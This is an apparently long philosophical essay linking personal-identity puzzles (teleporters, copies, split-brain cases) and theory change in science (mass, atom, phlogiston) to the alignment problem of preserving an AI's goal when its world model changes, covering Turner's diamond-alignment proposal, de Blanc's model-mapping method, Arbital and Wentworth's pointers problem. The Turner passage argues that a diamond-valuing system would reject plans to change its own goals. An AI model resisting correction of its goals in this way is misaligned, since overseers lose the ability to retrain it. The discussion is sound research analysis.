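Philosophers have had a version of this dispute about their own methods. Quine doubted that past use of "same person" settles unprecedented cases. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) conceded more to this doubt than he had at first. Replying to the philosopher Grant Gillett, who had objected to bizarre examples, he agreed that many concepts presuppose certain natural facts, and that if we imagine those facts away, "our concepts may simply fail to apply". But he said he had used his stories to examine our beliefs, not our concepts.

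This defense works for Parfit's purpose, since our reactions to the teleporter can reveal what we believe about survival even if they are wrong about the teleporter. It helps the wife at the spaceport less, because she already knows what she believes and wants to know whether it is true.

Wilkes (1988), in *Real people*, argued that thought experiments about personal identity give inconclusive results, and that real cases are stranger than invented ones anyway. She regarded a thought experiment as a limiting case of a real one. An experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so the inventor of a story should do the same, but philosophers seldom describe the background well enough. If teleporters regularly produced two husbands, people would presumably have different marriage laws and would have grown up expecting different things of a spouse. The story about Lefty and Righty leaves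 this out, so we react to it with the laws and expectations we have now.

Real cases come with all their background facts, and some are very strange. Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* describes patients whose surgeons had cut the fibers joining the two hemispheres of the brain to relieve severe epilepsy. After the surgery, each hemisphere receives what is in one half of the visual field and mainly controls one hand. In Parfit's simplified version of the tests, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. A question on each half asks which color is the only one he can see. One hand writes "red" and the other writes "blue". In an actual test, a patient held a pipe out of sight in his left hand and tried to write its name with that hand. He slowly wrote "PI", then sped up, changed the "I" to an "E" and finished the word as "PENCIL", apparently because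 the other hemisphere had guessed. The first hemisphere then took over again, crossed out the last five letters and drew a rough picture of a pipe.

The unity of mind that we take for granted in everyone we meet has broken down in some real people. Because these cases are real, nobody can object that they are impossible or, as Wilkes worries about invented cases, that their background is missing. Yet saying whether such a patient has one mind or two is no easier than saying where Parfit's traveler went. Parfit thinks the different answers about the traveler describe the same outcome. Using real cases doesn't by itself tell us how a concept applies when the facts it relied on no longer occur together.

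Tamar Gendler offers an explanation of why our verdicts might go wrong. According to *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity*, she argues that the concept of the same person has necessary and sufficient conditions, but that these conditions don't guide us when we apply the concept in everyday life. We presumably go by things like faces, voices and names instead. These shortcuts give the right results in actual cases but lead to errors about imaginary ones. The paper objects that Gendler mishandles her central example. Her dissertation, *Imaginary Exceptions* (1996), traces both the powers and the limits of thought experiments to the fact that they force us to make sense of exceptional cases.

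Gendler's and Quine's doubts would both make us cautious about the teleporter, but they are quite different. If Gendler is right, the concept of a person may determine whether the person on Mars is the one who left, and we are just bad at working out the answer. The wife could then hope to correct any mistake she made. Quine's doubt is that the question may have no answer.

Edouard Machery makes the broadest attack. In his summary of his 2017 book, *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he lists features of philosophers' cases that he thinks disturb our judgment. The cases are unusual, they separate properties that ordinarily go together, and they mix relevant and irrelevant details. His example is a Gettier case, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. In one such case, a woman reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Ordinarily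 a person who has good reasons and is right has also used a reliable method, so we rarely have to decide which of these are necessary for knowledge.

Machery also relies on experiments in which people's verdicts varied with things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which they read the cases. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) explains why he thinks philosophers end up using cases that produce unreliable verdicts. Rival philosophical theories mostly agree about everyday life, so choosing between them requires cases far from everyday life that separate things that usually go together. Accounts of personal identity disagree mostly about such cases, where our verdicts are least reliable if Machery is right.

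In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Herman Cappelen replies that unusual cases can be easy to judge. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but we would have no trouble calling one an elephant. This seems to refute the claim that rarity alone makes judgments unreliable. Cappelen thinks the point will extend to the other disturbing features, but that is harder to accept. An orange elephant separates an elephant's anatomy from its usual gray skin, but nobody thought the gray skin made it an elephant. The man from Mars has the traveler's memories without his body, and there are serious reasons to think either one makes him the same man. So we may be able to predict which unusual cases will cause trouble, namely those that separate features we would have given as reasons for our judgments.

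Other critics think Machery's argument defeats itself. Dixon's *X-Phi within its Proper Bounds* (2024) claims that the argument's premises, when stated precisely, either undermine themselves or lack justification. Even if this objection succeeds against general skepticism about philosophers' cases, it gives us no reason to trust any particular verdict about a teleporter.

*The Reliability of Case Judgments*, an article on a philosophy blog, suggests why experience helps with some concepts more than others. We may begin with a "starter concept" of fish, a few rudimentary beliefs that lead us to misclassify dolphins or eels. Biologists can correct it by examining the animals. A philosopher who only thinks about an imaginary case can consult only the starter beliefs. Doctors could also examine the man from Mars, but the story already tells us everything they would find.

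Weber, in *De Se Modal Illusions*, argues that when we imagine strange cases happening to ourselves, impossible things can seem possible and possible things impossible. We can easily picture going to sleep on Earth and waking up on Mars, but a man newly made on Mars, who had never been to Earth, would have exactly the memories we are picturing. If Weber is right, the fact that we can easily imagine the trip is no evidence that we could make it.

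### Steering by typical examples

Perhaps none of this matters to someone who only wants to keep valuing diamonds. People come to want diamonds without defining them, and Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, thinks an AI could do the same.

Turner imagines a system that first learns general concepts from a great deal of data, much of it about diamonds, and then learns to move around by imitating people. Its trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching other things they swap in, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. He expects this training to strengthen a link between the system's existing concept of diamond and approaching, because few of its other concepts would separate the rewarded cases from the penalized ones. The trainers then set it harder and harder tasks, with a diamond at the end of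 each.

If this works, the system steers toward typical diamonds, and more strongly toward the most typical ones. Turner thinks the system can then ignore questions about how pure a diamond has to be or which arrangements of atoms count. When it becomes cleverer, it will steer toward futures that contain typical diamonds. It only has to make a lot of diamonds, rather than as many as possible. Turner considers a diamond maximizer extremely difficult to build and a poor place to start.

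Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers devised the diamond maximizer, doubts that the system would end up making diamonds at all. He argues that training only about diamonds would produce a stupid robot, and that training that demands intelligence would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The system might also acquire goals that only resemble wanting diamonds to exist, such as seeking glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds.

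These related goals could coexist without conflict until the system began to examine its goals and tried to make them consistent. Soares expects the result to depend heavily on how it did so. In his human example, many people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this in himself might decide to care more about people he can't see or less about those he can, and his earlier behavior fits either decision.

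Turner agrees that the diamond goal might fail to form properly, but he thinks training could fix that. He answers the worry about reflection by arguing that a system that mostly makes decisions according to whether they lead to more diamonds will turn down any plan that leads to fewer, including a plan to change its own goals. Similarly, he says he could look for a situation that would fool him into believing he was with his friends, but he doesn't, because he can predict that he would be daydreaming and his friends would be elsewhere.

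This answer works well for glass and daydreams, where the system's present concept clearly settles what counts as a diamond, but less well where the concept doesn't settle it. Suppose the system discovers that it can make lonsdaleite more cheaply than ordinary diamond. It wants to reject plans that lead to fewer diamonds, but its training left open whether this plan does, since nobody penalized it for approaching lonsdaleite. Degrees of typicality don't settle the question either. A large, clear lonsdaleite crystal would be a very typical diamond if appearance and hardness matter most, and a less typical one if the stacking of the layers does. To say which, we would need to know how the features compare when they conflict, and they never conflicted in training.

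Turner lists a problem of this kind among his open questions. His system at first thinks of itself as a robot with a body, and it likes being near diamonds. If it later learns that it runs on servers scattered across a large computing center, it may no longer know what "near" means. As far as it could tell, the distance from its body to a diamond had always been the same as the distance from whatever was doing its thinking.

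### Whether a limited range is enough

A concept that works only in familiar conditions may be all that anyone needs. People have loved their husbands, wives and dogs for thousands of years without a clear way to decide whether a replica would be the same person or animal. A jeweler who orders ten thousand stones from her usual suppliers won't receive any lonsdaleite, so she has no reason to worry about whether it counts as real diamond.

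How much this reassures a designer depends partly on how hard the agent searches. The jeweler deals only with what the market offers. A diamond maximizer would search everywhere for whatever is easiest to make and still counts as diamond, including among cases its designers never considered. Turner's system only has to make plenty of diamonds, so it would have less reason to search those cases.

But people also leave familiar conditions without meaning to test their concepts. Doctors who wanted to help women who couldn't carry a child turned to surrogacy, which made it unclear whether "mother" meant the woman who provided the egg or the woman who gave birth. General Electric wanted better grinding tools, and the diamonds it made for them raised the question of whether a synthetic diamond is a real one.

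### What would tell the views apart

A questionnaire that showed people their own conflicting answers about copies would help decide between Gendler's diagnosis and Quine's. The results would support Gendler's if people called one of the answers a mistake, and Quine's if they thought both were equally reasonable.

Wei Dai's account could be tested on physicists. If they had redefined their values in terms of the ontology of physics, they should find questions about copies and merged minds easier than other people do. If they only consult physics and otherwise keep the everyday model, they should be as confused as everyone else by cases that model doesn't cover. A survey comparing the two groups would be cheap to run, although physicists might also differ from others in how much science fiction they had read.

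Researchers can repeat an experiment with artificial learners many times, whereas they can't raise Ava fifty times with the same dog and offer her a clone each time. They can train fifty agents on the same levels, with the coin always at the end, varying only the random settings each agent starts from, and then move the coin. If all fifty ran to the same place, something about the way such agents learn would be determining which goal they acquire when several fit the training equally well. Turner and Pope could then ask what it was, and whether people have anything like it. If some agents went for the coin and others for the wall, the training would not have determined the goal, and where each agent went would depend on its random starting settings.

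## What an old term refers to after its theory is replaced

Nobody can raise Ava fifty times, but scientists have replaced their theories many times and left records of how they used words before and after. They kept the word "atom", even though much of what people had believed about atoms was false, but dropped "phlogiston". Philosophers of science have tried to explain the difference, and their explanations may help with "the same person", since people may have been using that phrase with a false theory of persons in mind.

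### Newton's mass

Newtonian physicists believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass doesn't depend on how fast it moves. According to special relativity, no quantity has both properties, but one quantity has the first and another has the second.

Rest mass: *m* = *E*₀ / *c*²

Relativistic mass: *M* = *E* / *c*²

Here *c* is the speed of light, *E*₀ is a body's energy at rest, and *E* is its total energy, including its energy of motion. Rest mass *m* is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass *M* grows with speed *v*: *M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). As an article on Physics Forums points out, relativistic mass preserves Newton's formula for momentum, because momentum equals *Mv*. LibreTexts' *Momentum* uses rest mass instead, so it divides *mv* by the square root.

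A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms when it moves at 60 percent of the speed of light. For a cannonball flying at 300 meters per second, the two masses differ by about one part in two trillion. Newton could not have measured the difference and had no reason to suspect that there were two quantities.

Hartry Field used this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that there is no determinate fact about which quantity Newtonians meant by "mass", and that the word partially referred to both. We can treat the two quantities as sharpenings of "mass" and check some Newtonian sentences against each.

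| Sentence | Relativistic mass | Rest mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon. | true | true | determinately true |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. | true | false | indeterminate |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed. | false | true | indeterminate |
| The two previous sentences are both true. | false | false | determinately false |

A Newtonian who said that the Earth has more mass than the Moon was right, even though there is no fact about which quantity he was comparing. His theory could be false although neither law is determinately false on its own, because each law is true of some quantity but no quantity satisfies both (last row).

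Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass, but that doesn't by itself show that Newton meant rest mass. Physicists still argue about the word. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends relativistic mass because mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and this resistance increases as a particle approaches the speed of light. Strassler replies to arguments of this kind that no definition of mass will preserve all of Newton's equations, since force equals mass times acceleration only in special cases. Both sides are arguing about which quantity should be called "mass" now. The answer would tell us what Newton meant only if his own use of the word had already favored one of those quantities.

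Cases like this led the historian of science Thomas Kuhn to the more drastic conclusion that some statements of an older theory cannot be expressed in a language adequate for its successor. Field's account is partly compatible with this, because neither "rest mass" nor "relativistic mass" is a translation of Newton's "mass". But the table shows that we can often judge whether an old sentence was true without being able to translate it.

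### Names in a detective story

David Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) uses a detective story to illustrate his theory of how scientific words get their meanings. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they understand them, because X, Y and Z are whichever three people did all this. If they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard respectively played the three roles, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

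Lewis thought that a theory introduces its new words in the same way. Suppose we write the whole theory as one sentence, T[*t*], in which *t* is the new word. If we replace *t* with a variable, we get T[*x*], which describes a role without naming anything. The word *t* names the one thing that fits that role.

Theories usually contain mistakes, so Lewis relaxed this rule. A word names whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. If Peacock really went to the attic at 11:37, nobody fits the detective's story exactly, but Y is still Peacock. Lewis admitted that this kind of nearness is hard to analyze.

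Now suppose that Green, White and Scarlet fit the detective's story just as well as Plum, Peacock and Mustard. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis held that the names in the story would then refer to nobody, because a theorist who introduces a name implies that only one thing fits it. If we treated "mass" this way, it would have referred to nothing, and Newtonians would have been wrong to say that the Earth has more mass than the Moon. Lewis later changed his mind, and in *Reduction of Mind* he thought it might be better to call such a word ambiguous in reference, an idea he credited to Field.

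Lewis also left open which version of a theory fixes the meaning of its words. If the current version does, scientists unknowingly change the meaning of "electron" slightly whenever they revise their theory. If the original version does, a historian may know more than a physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis thought either position could be defended, though each had drawbacks, and he hoped the truth lay in between.

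### Kept, dropped and split

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, uses "atom" as an example of a word that a theory defines. Atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, each element has its own type of atom, and atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios. Only one kind of thing fits this description. People had also believed that atoms have no parts, and the word comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but the physicists who split atoms did not conclude that atoms don't exist.

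Papineau argues that there is usually no exact list of the beliefs that define a word. Some beliefs definitely belong to the definition, some definitely don't, and the rest are doubtful. If the definite beliefs single out one thing, and that thing also fits the doubtful ones, the word refers to it whichever doubtful beliefs we include. But if indivisibility was one of the doubtful beliefs about atoms, "atom" would have been indeterminate between referring to what we now call atoms and referring to nothing, until scientists settled the matter by keeping the word.

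Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Things that burn take up oxygen instead, and no substance comes close to doing what phlogiston was supposed to do. The related term "dephlogisticated air" is harder to judge. Joseph Priestley used it for a gas he had made, in which things burned unusually well, because he thought the gas was air without its phlogiston. The gas was oxygen. Lewis thought it indeterminate whether the term referred to oxygen or to nothing. Philip Kitcher proposed that it depended on the occasion, so that Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas that he and his mice had breathed, and to nothing when he meant air with the phlogiston removed.

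"Jade" ended up with more than one referent. Europeans thought jade was a single mineral until Damour found that it was two. Mineralogists now say "nephrite" or "jadeite", while dealers still sell both as jade.

| Word | What people wrongly believed | What came near | What happened to the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| atom | it has no parts | one kind of thing | scientists kept it |
| phlogiston | burning things give it off | nothing | scientists dropped it |
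| mass | one quantity obeys both of Newton's laws | two quantities | physicists distinguished two kinds of mass |
| jade | it is one mineral | two minerals | mineralogists split it, dealers kept it |

The number of near candidates seems to explain all four outcomes, but this explanation looks better than it is because we already know the outcome when we judge how near a candidate came. For example, phlogiston theorists thought a metal loses phlogiston when it rusts, and chemists now think it loses electrons. If someone had discovered electrons in 1780, chemists might have called them phlogiston and said earlier writers had been wrong about some details. Wilson's Druids classified the bomber by where they first saw it, and chemists may similarly have dropped "phlogiston" partly because they discovered oxygen first.

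What an old term refers to also depends on which beliefs people would give up before they gave up the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* mentions the suggestion that talk about Zeus's thunderbolts was really about electrical discharges. An ancient Greek who learned about electricity could have gone on calling those discharges lightning, but he would probably have concluded that there were no thunderbolts of Zeus, because their coming from Zeus was the point of the phrase.

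Lewis (1997) thinks, in *Naming the Colours*, that we can give up some of our everyday beliefs about colors. But if a theory implied that colors disappear whenever nobody is looking, he thinks we should doubt that it was about colors.

### Whether reference can settle anything

Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, argue that philosophers often draw conclusions about what exists from theories about words, and leave out a necessary step. A wife who wants to know whether her husband has come home is asking about him, not about the word "husband".

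One of their examples is belief. Suppose brain scientists find that most of what we say about beliefs is false. Someone who accepts a theory like Lewis's may infer that "belief" refers to nothing, so there are no beliefs. The philosopher William Lycan prefers a theory like Putnam's, on which a word can refer to something because of a causal history that links the two, even if the word's users are badly mistaken about the thing. He infers that "belief" refers to some inner state we have misdescribed, so there are beliefs, even though he and the first person could agree completely about brains.

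Both arguments assume that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Bishop and Stich accept this principle, and say that a relation between words and things must satisfy it to be reference. But the two theories link "belief" to different things, so at most one of them can describe a relation that satisfies the principle. Each philosopher therefore has to show that his own theory describes such a relation. Bishop and Stich know of nobody who has seriously tried, though they don't claim that it is impossible.

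Stich has a second doubt, which Papineau reports but does not share. Even if our intuitions picked out one relation between words and things as reference, that relation might not be especially important.

Physicists can largely ignore both doubts. They know what rest mass and relativistic mass each do, and if they never find out what Newton referred to, they lose only a way of judging whether his sentences were true. But the wife at the spaceport formed her wish in the old words. If a philosopher proved to her that "husband" had always referred to a living organism, because of some causal chain that began at her wedding, she could still reasonably ask why that chain should determine whom she goes home with.

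### Persons without an indivisible self

Suppose people ordinarily believe that each of us has a self that carries our memories and character, is either wholly present or wholly absent, and can't become two. Suppose they also believe that this self's presence tomorrow is what makes it reasonable to fear tomorrow's pain. It is unclear from surveys how many people believe all this, since many respondents accepted that Derek was on two planets at once. But if people do believe it, and no such self exists, we can ask whether "my husband" has ever referred to anyone.

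The word "husband" is more like "atom" than "phlogiston". Most of what a wife believes about her husband is true whether or not he has an indivisible self, such as that he comes home in the evening, remembers the morning and feels pain. Lewis grants that nothing may fit our everyday psychological words perfectly, but thinks we shouldn't doubt that some things fit them well enough. "Atom" likewise stayed in use after people stopped believing that atoms are indivisible. But there was only one kind of thing "atom" could still refer to, whereas there are several for "husband".

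"Person" could refer to a living organism, a brain, or a chain of memory and character with any reliable cause. The organism best fits the belief that one person can't become two, because a grown organism is very unlikely to divide. The chain best fits the belief that a person's memories and character go wherever the person goes. None of them fits the belief that a person must be either wholly present or wholly absent, because each can gradually turn into something else.

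No candidate seems clearly nearest. To rank them, we would need to know how much each of the old beliefs counts. Lewis thinks everyday theories have no sharp line between what is essential to them and what isn't, and no "secret fact" about where it lies. The surveys don't show how much each belief counts either. People gave more of the insurance money to whoever would have their memories and personality, which favors the chain of memory and character. But they also expected to feel painful shots after losing both, which favors the organism.

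"The same person" therefore resembles "mass" more than "atom". At everyday speeds the two kinds of mass are practically equal, and in everyday life the organism, the brain and the chain of memory and character that might each be the husband go everywhere together. "The man who came home is the man who left" is true of all three, just as "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true of both kinds of mass. "The man from Mars is my husband" is true if the husband is the chain of memory and character, but false if he is the organism or the brain. People who say both that nobody without their memories could be them and that they would feel the shots even without those memories may be repeating the Newtonians' mistake, because each belief is true of something but no single thing makes both true.

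Physicists dealt with "mass" by using two terms, and the wife can do the same. She can correctly say that the man from Mars continues her husband's mind but is not the organism she married. But she still wouldn't know whether her wish for her husband's return had been about the mind or the organism.

### Why "real diamond" is easier

Everything that people believed in when they talked about diamonds does exist. They believed that diamonds were hard, clear crystals and that all of them came out of the ground. Physicists worked out the structure of the crystals, and Hall disproved the second belief in 1954 by making diamonds in a press.

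For the word "diamond" on its own, the crystal structure seems the nearest candidate, at least for grown stones. It explains why diamonds are hard and why they sparkle, while coming from a mine explains neither. Adding "real" brings back a tie between two candidates, because the word can mean "not an imitation" or "not manufactured".

This tie causes much less trouble than the one about husbands. A mined diamond is real on both readings, so a buyer who can't decide what she means can still get what she wants if she is willing to pay for it. The wife has no such option, because nobody at the spaceport has both the mind and the body of the man she married. Many stones can also be real diamonds at once, so a jeweler who counts a grown stone as real doesn't have to reject the mined one beside it. But the wife married only one man, so if she accepts Lefty as him, she can't accept Righty as well.

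Lonsdaleite is a harder case because its structure differs from that of ordinary diamond, and structure is what made one candidate the closest match for the old term. Even so, a buyer who wants ordinary diamond can ask for cubic crystals.

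## Methods for carrying a goal into a new model of the world

Alignment researchers have proposed several methods for getting an artificial agent to restate its goal whenever its model of the world changes, as the diamond buyer can restate her order. Learning that diamonds consist of quarks is a fairly easy test of these methods, because nearly everyone agrees what the agent should do. It is harder to say what the agent should do when one husband has become two men.

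### A map between two models

De Blanc worked out a method for simple models with a finite number of states. The agent can't see which state the world is in. At each step it acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. We can write such a model as tables of probabilities. For each action, a table *T* gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and another table *A* gives the chance of each signal in each state.

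Suppose the agent's old model has tables *T*₀ and *A*₀, and its new model has tables *T*₁ and *A*₁. The agent's goal is a utility function *U*, which gives each old state a value. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

To find φ, he adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it needn't exactly undo φ. With good maps, the agent could use either model to do the other's work. It could translate a new state into old terms, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. De Blanc chooses the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

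For each action: *D*(*T*₁ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀φ) + *D*(*T*₀ ‖ φ*T*₁φ⁻¹)

For the signals: *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of each table. It measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero for a perfect match, and infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in both signal terms, which gives the tables different sizes. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

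De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It thinks the corridor has four squares, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five. He ran a search program ten times from random starting points. In the best result, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle square matched the two old middle squares about equally. Only the right-hand end had a value of 1, so the agent would still go there. Most people would agree with that result, which the program reached without labels on the squares.

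### One husband, two letter-writers

Now suppose the old model contains one person and the new one contains two copies of him. The wife is on Earth, waiting for letters from Mars. In her old model, her husband is either well (value 1) or ill (value 0), his health doesn't change, and his letters report it truthfully. In her new model, two men stepped out of the machines. Lefty is well and Righty is ill, and each letter is equally likely to come from either.

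The new model has only one state, so φ comes down to a single number *p*, the weight it gives to "my husband is well". If *q* is the share of letters that Lefty writes, the part of de Blanc's total that depends on *p* is

−(1 + *q*) log *p* − (2 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

and it is smallest when *p* = (1 + *q*)/3. Since "well" has a value of 1 and "ill" has a value of 0, *p* is also the value of the new state.

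| Share of letters from Lefty | Value of the new state |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.63 |

When the men write equally often, the method gives a value of one half, whether a hidden fact makes Lefty her husband or there is no fact about which man he is. She would also have arrived at one half if nobody had copied her husband and she had no idea whether he was ill. The value therefore doesn't show which of these cases she is in.

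It also depends on how often each man writes, which is irrelevant to who the husband is. If Lefty starts writing three letters for each one of Righty's, the value rises to 0.58, though neither man's health or history has changed. The method also can't conclude that only Lefty is the husband, even if there is an excellent argument that he is. If φ gave all its weight to Lefty, the new model could not reproduce the old state in which the husband was ill, and the total would be infinite.

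Designers might treat a poor fit as a warning, but they would have to decide how poor is too poor. With equal letters, even the best map leaves a total mismatch of 4 bits, whereas two identical models would give zero. The corridor models, with five squares and four, don't match perfectly either, yet the method handled them well. A poor fit might only mean that the new model is more detailed than the old one.

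De Blanc called his method ad hoc and admitted that it isn't practical for large models. He hoped others would find better methods and suggested studying how humans reinterpret their own values, as Turner and Pope did later.

An agent that can directly observe how well it is doing doesn't need such a map. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents that revise their beliefs about causes, includes utility as one variable in the agent's model. It adds that we might reasonably assume the agent can always determine this variable, whatever else it observes. Such an agent could revise the rest of its model without losing its goal. But the wife wants her husband, and she can't tell just by looking whether she has him, because both men look like him.

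### Rescuing a value

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something we value turns out to be made of something else, we should by default feel the same way about what it is made of. The article presents this as advice about what to value, not as a description of what people do.

To illustrate the rule, Arbital imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake, much as we want our friends to be happy even when we aren't there to see it. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Nobody gets a warm feeling from picturing particles bumping into each other, so some people conclude that heat doesn't exist and the universe is a cold place. Arbital replies that their feelings respond to the picture of the world they were born with, so it's no surprise that a picture from physics leaves them unmoved. The discovery doesn't change the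 fact that the water in the bath is hot. Saying that heat doesn't exist amounts here to recommending that people stop caring about warmth, even though it sounds like a claim about physics.

Arbital bases its argument for the rescue on what a person who is still confused already feels. It doesn't claim that consistency requires the rescue, because she could consistently either stop caring about warmth or care about the motion of particles.

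Heat is easy to rescue because only one thing underlies it. Arbital also considers people who had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. When they learn that the two are physically unrelated, they might go on valuing both or change how they feel about one, and the default rule doesn't determine which. The wife is in a similar position. Her concept of "my husband" had always rested on both a living organism and a chain of memories, and only one of them came back from Mars.

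People can also go back to an earlier stage of their thinking. Suppose the lovers of warmth had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral theory around it. When they learned that there was no such fluid, they should return to the feeling they had before the theory and attach it to the motion of particles. It would be silly to look for the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that instead.

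But if people are born with a belief, they have no earlier one to go back to. Arbital's example is a species of aliens with an inborn sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. When they begin to doubt this, they can only adapt the idea, perhaps by obeying queens who know a great deal. It isn't clear whether the idea of an indivisible self is more like caloric or the Hive Queen. If people learn it from religion or philosophy, the wife can drop the belief and still love her husband. If human minds represent other people that way from birth, she can only adapt the idea, and she could do so in a way that either includes or excludes the man from Mars.

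Arbital suggests that a good rescue gives the result people would have taken for granted if they had always known the truth. This test works well for heat. Children who grew up with teleporters would presumably also take for granted some view about whether the arriving passengers are the same people who left, but their view might depend on how they first came across the case, as with Wilson's Druids and the bomber.

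### Carbon with two extra neutrons

Even a diamond maximizer may face such a choice. Suppose it knows about carbon atoms but not neutrons, and then discovers that most carbon nuclei contain six neutrons, while a very few, those of carbon-14, contain eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The agent has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

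Arbital's article on ontology identification argues that this is a choice about values, like deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. The agent may know everything about both kinds of atom, but its old goal mentioned only carbon, and nobody who wrote or pursued that goal had distinguished the two. We couldn't guess which considerations the agent would use to decide without knowing more about it.

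Chemists count carbon-14 as carbon because they classify atoms by their number of protons, which largely determines the chemical behavior they are interested in. Someone who wanted diamonds to last forever would have a reason to exclude carbon-14, because it is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen. The Alignment Forum's definition avoids the problem by allowing any number of neutrons, but whoever wrote it already knew about isotopes. The definition would not help with a distinction that physicists have yet to discover.

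Arbital suggests separating the routine part of the problem from the difficult part. A formula might at least carry the goal over to ordinary carbon and flag doubtful cases, such as carbon-14, for the agent to ask its programmers about. Arbital recommends this over letting the agent spread its goal across all the candidates, as though one were right and the agent didn't know which. De Blanc's method spreads the goal in this way when it values the two men's situation at one half.

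But an agent that wants to ask its programmers has to find them in its new model. If it identifies them as things made of carbon atoms, and the new model contains only quantum fields, it has the original problem again. If somebody has copied the programmers, it also has to decide which ones to ask.

Arbital also sketches ways to find diamond in a model whose workings people can read. Designers could search it for things that each bond to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern, or for whatever causes the pictures that people label "diamond". Neither method would single out Lefty or Righty as the husband. Any description of him that mentions only his mind and body would fit both equally well. A search for the cause of all the wife's memories of her marriage would lead to the man who stepped into the scanner, and both Lefty and Righty came out of it.

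### Variables inside someone else's model

Asking people is also less reliable than it sounds. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds. One of those worlds has a genocide under way in a distant country. If the pictures don't show it, he will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If some of them show news reports of mass graves, he will rank it lower, but the AI may learn only that he doesn't want genocides to be reported.

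Wentworth's explanation is that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which a model includes to explain what someone observes but which nobody observes directly, such as the inside of a tree or the happiness of a stranger. People care about the actual state of these things, not just their own estimates of it. But a latent variable belongs to a particular model, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to it. In his example, someone wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. An AI that uses her model of the world will make bad predictions, while one that uses a better model may find nothing in it that her values refer to.

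He doesn't think every concept has this problem. Trees are a pattern found all over the Earth, and an alien with very different ideas could still notice that studying one tree helps predict others. So the pointers problem, as he calls it, is to work out which latent variables correspond to something outside the model, and what they correspond to.

Unlike ghosts, which correspond to nothing in the new model, the husband could correspond to more than one thing in it. The wife's past behavior can't narrow down the candidates, because she has never made a choice that depended on which of two copies was her husband. Wentworth similarly points out that a person's choices can't reveal how much she values people whom those choices never affect.

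One suggested remedy is to let the AI use whatever model the person herself would trust to keep track of what she cares about. For example, she might think of depression as a single hidden condition, when it is really a cluster of symptoms that reinforce each other. She could still recognize that a very good psychiatrist understands it better, and accept the psychiatrist's judgment of whether her brother has recovered. This seems sensible when she can tell who the experts are. But once everyone knows exactly what the machines on Mars did, it is hard to say what would make somebody an expert on whether Lefty is her husband.

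### Concepts that survive a change of model

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical account of the concepts that should be available to any observer, as trees seem to be. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of her latent variable, Λ, can be worked out from the values of Bob's, whichever ones he uses. The only restriction is that each agent's latent variables must account for every connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂.

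Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions.

Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂), for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about one part of the world by studying the other. Redundancy means that she can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to satisfying both. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner, and once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn practically nothing about the molecules in one corner from the exact positions of those in another. So the goal of de Blanc's agent, which is to keep a region at a certain temperature, should carry over to quantum physics, at least in such conditions.

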